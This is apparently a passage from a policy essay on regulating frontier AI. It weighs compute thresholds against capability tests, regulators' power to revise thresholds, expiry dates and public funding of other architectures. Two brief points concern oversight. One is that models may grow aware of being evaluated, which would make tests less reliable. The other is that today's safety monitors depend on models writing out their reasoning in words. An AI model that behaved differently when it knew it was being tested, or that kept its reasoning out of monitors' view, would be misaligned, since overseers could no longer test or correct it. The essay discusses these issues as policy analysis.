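The FCC could measure whether a signal fitted its channel, but the term "high-impact capabilities" is vague. Developers cannot be sure in advance whether it covers their model, and small firms are less able to afford lawyers to find out. Test results also depend on effort. A tester who lets Ord's small model answer in a fifth of a second will probably find it harmless. It is better to ask, as Goemans and colleagues describe, what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, but a regulator then has to decide whether to assume the resources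 of a student with a laptop or a government with a data centre. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated, which would make any test less reliable.

Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together, because a regulator can use compute to identify early which models to examine, then use the tests to decide which duties apply. Ord describes a version with two compute thresholds, 10^26 FLOP for any model and perhaps 10^24 for models trained to reason at length. This would catch the model in the worked case, but it would make the rule more complicated, and many more developers would have to check whether it applies to them.

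A regulator with the power to revise a threshold can update an outdated number without reopening the whole law. The Commission and BIS have this power, while California's technology department can only recommend changes. But a regulator can also raise a threshold under pressure from industry, and companies find it hard to plan around a number that may change. Requiring regulators to publish their reasons and give a few months' notice would limit both problems, though it would slow revisions somewhat.

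An expiry date forces a review, while a power to revise the rule only permits one. SB 53 was fourteen months old when McCandlish disclosed how many frontier models fell below its threshold, which suggests reviewing the threshold every year or two. However, a divided legislature might fail to renew the rule and leave nothing in its place. Lawmakers can avoid this by making only the threshold expire, with a lower one taking effect automatically if nobody acts. Companies that wanted the higher threshold would then have a reason to ask for the review.

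Waiting until researchers agree on a good measure favours whatever is already spreading, as delay did with TCP. The time horizons METR measures are growing so fast that a government that waited two years for a better test would first use it on systems very different from today's. A rough threshold also gives officials experience of dealing with the companies, which they will need under any later measure.

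Governments can also depend less on one design by funding other architectures, as China does. Most of these projects will probably fail, and fair trials are expensive. A successful one could also make many of today's safety methods stop working. Those methods, including the monitors that Pachocki hopes to replace, rely on models writing out their reasoning in words, which a better design might not do. A government that pays for new architectures should also pay for ways to test and monitor them, and require working versions of those methods before it funds the largest runs.
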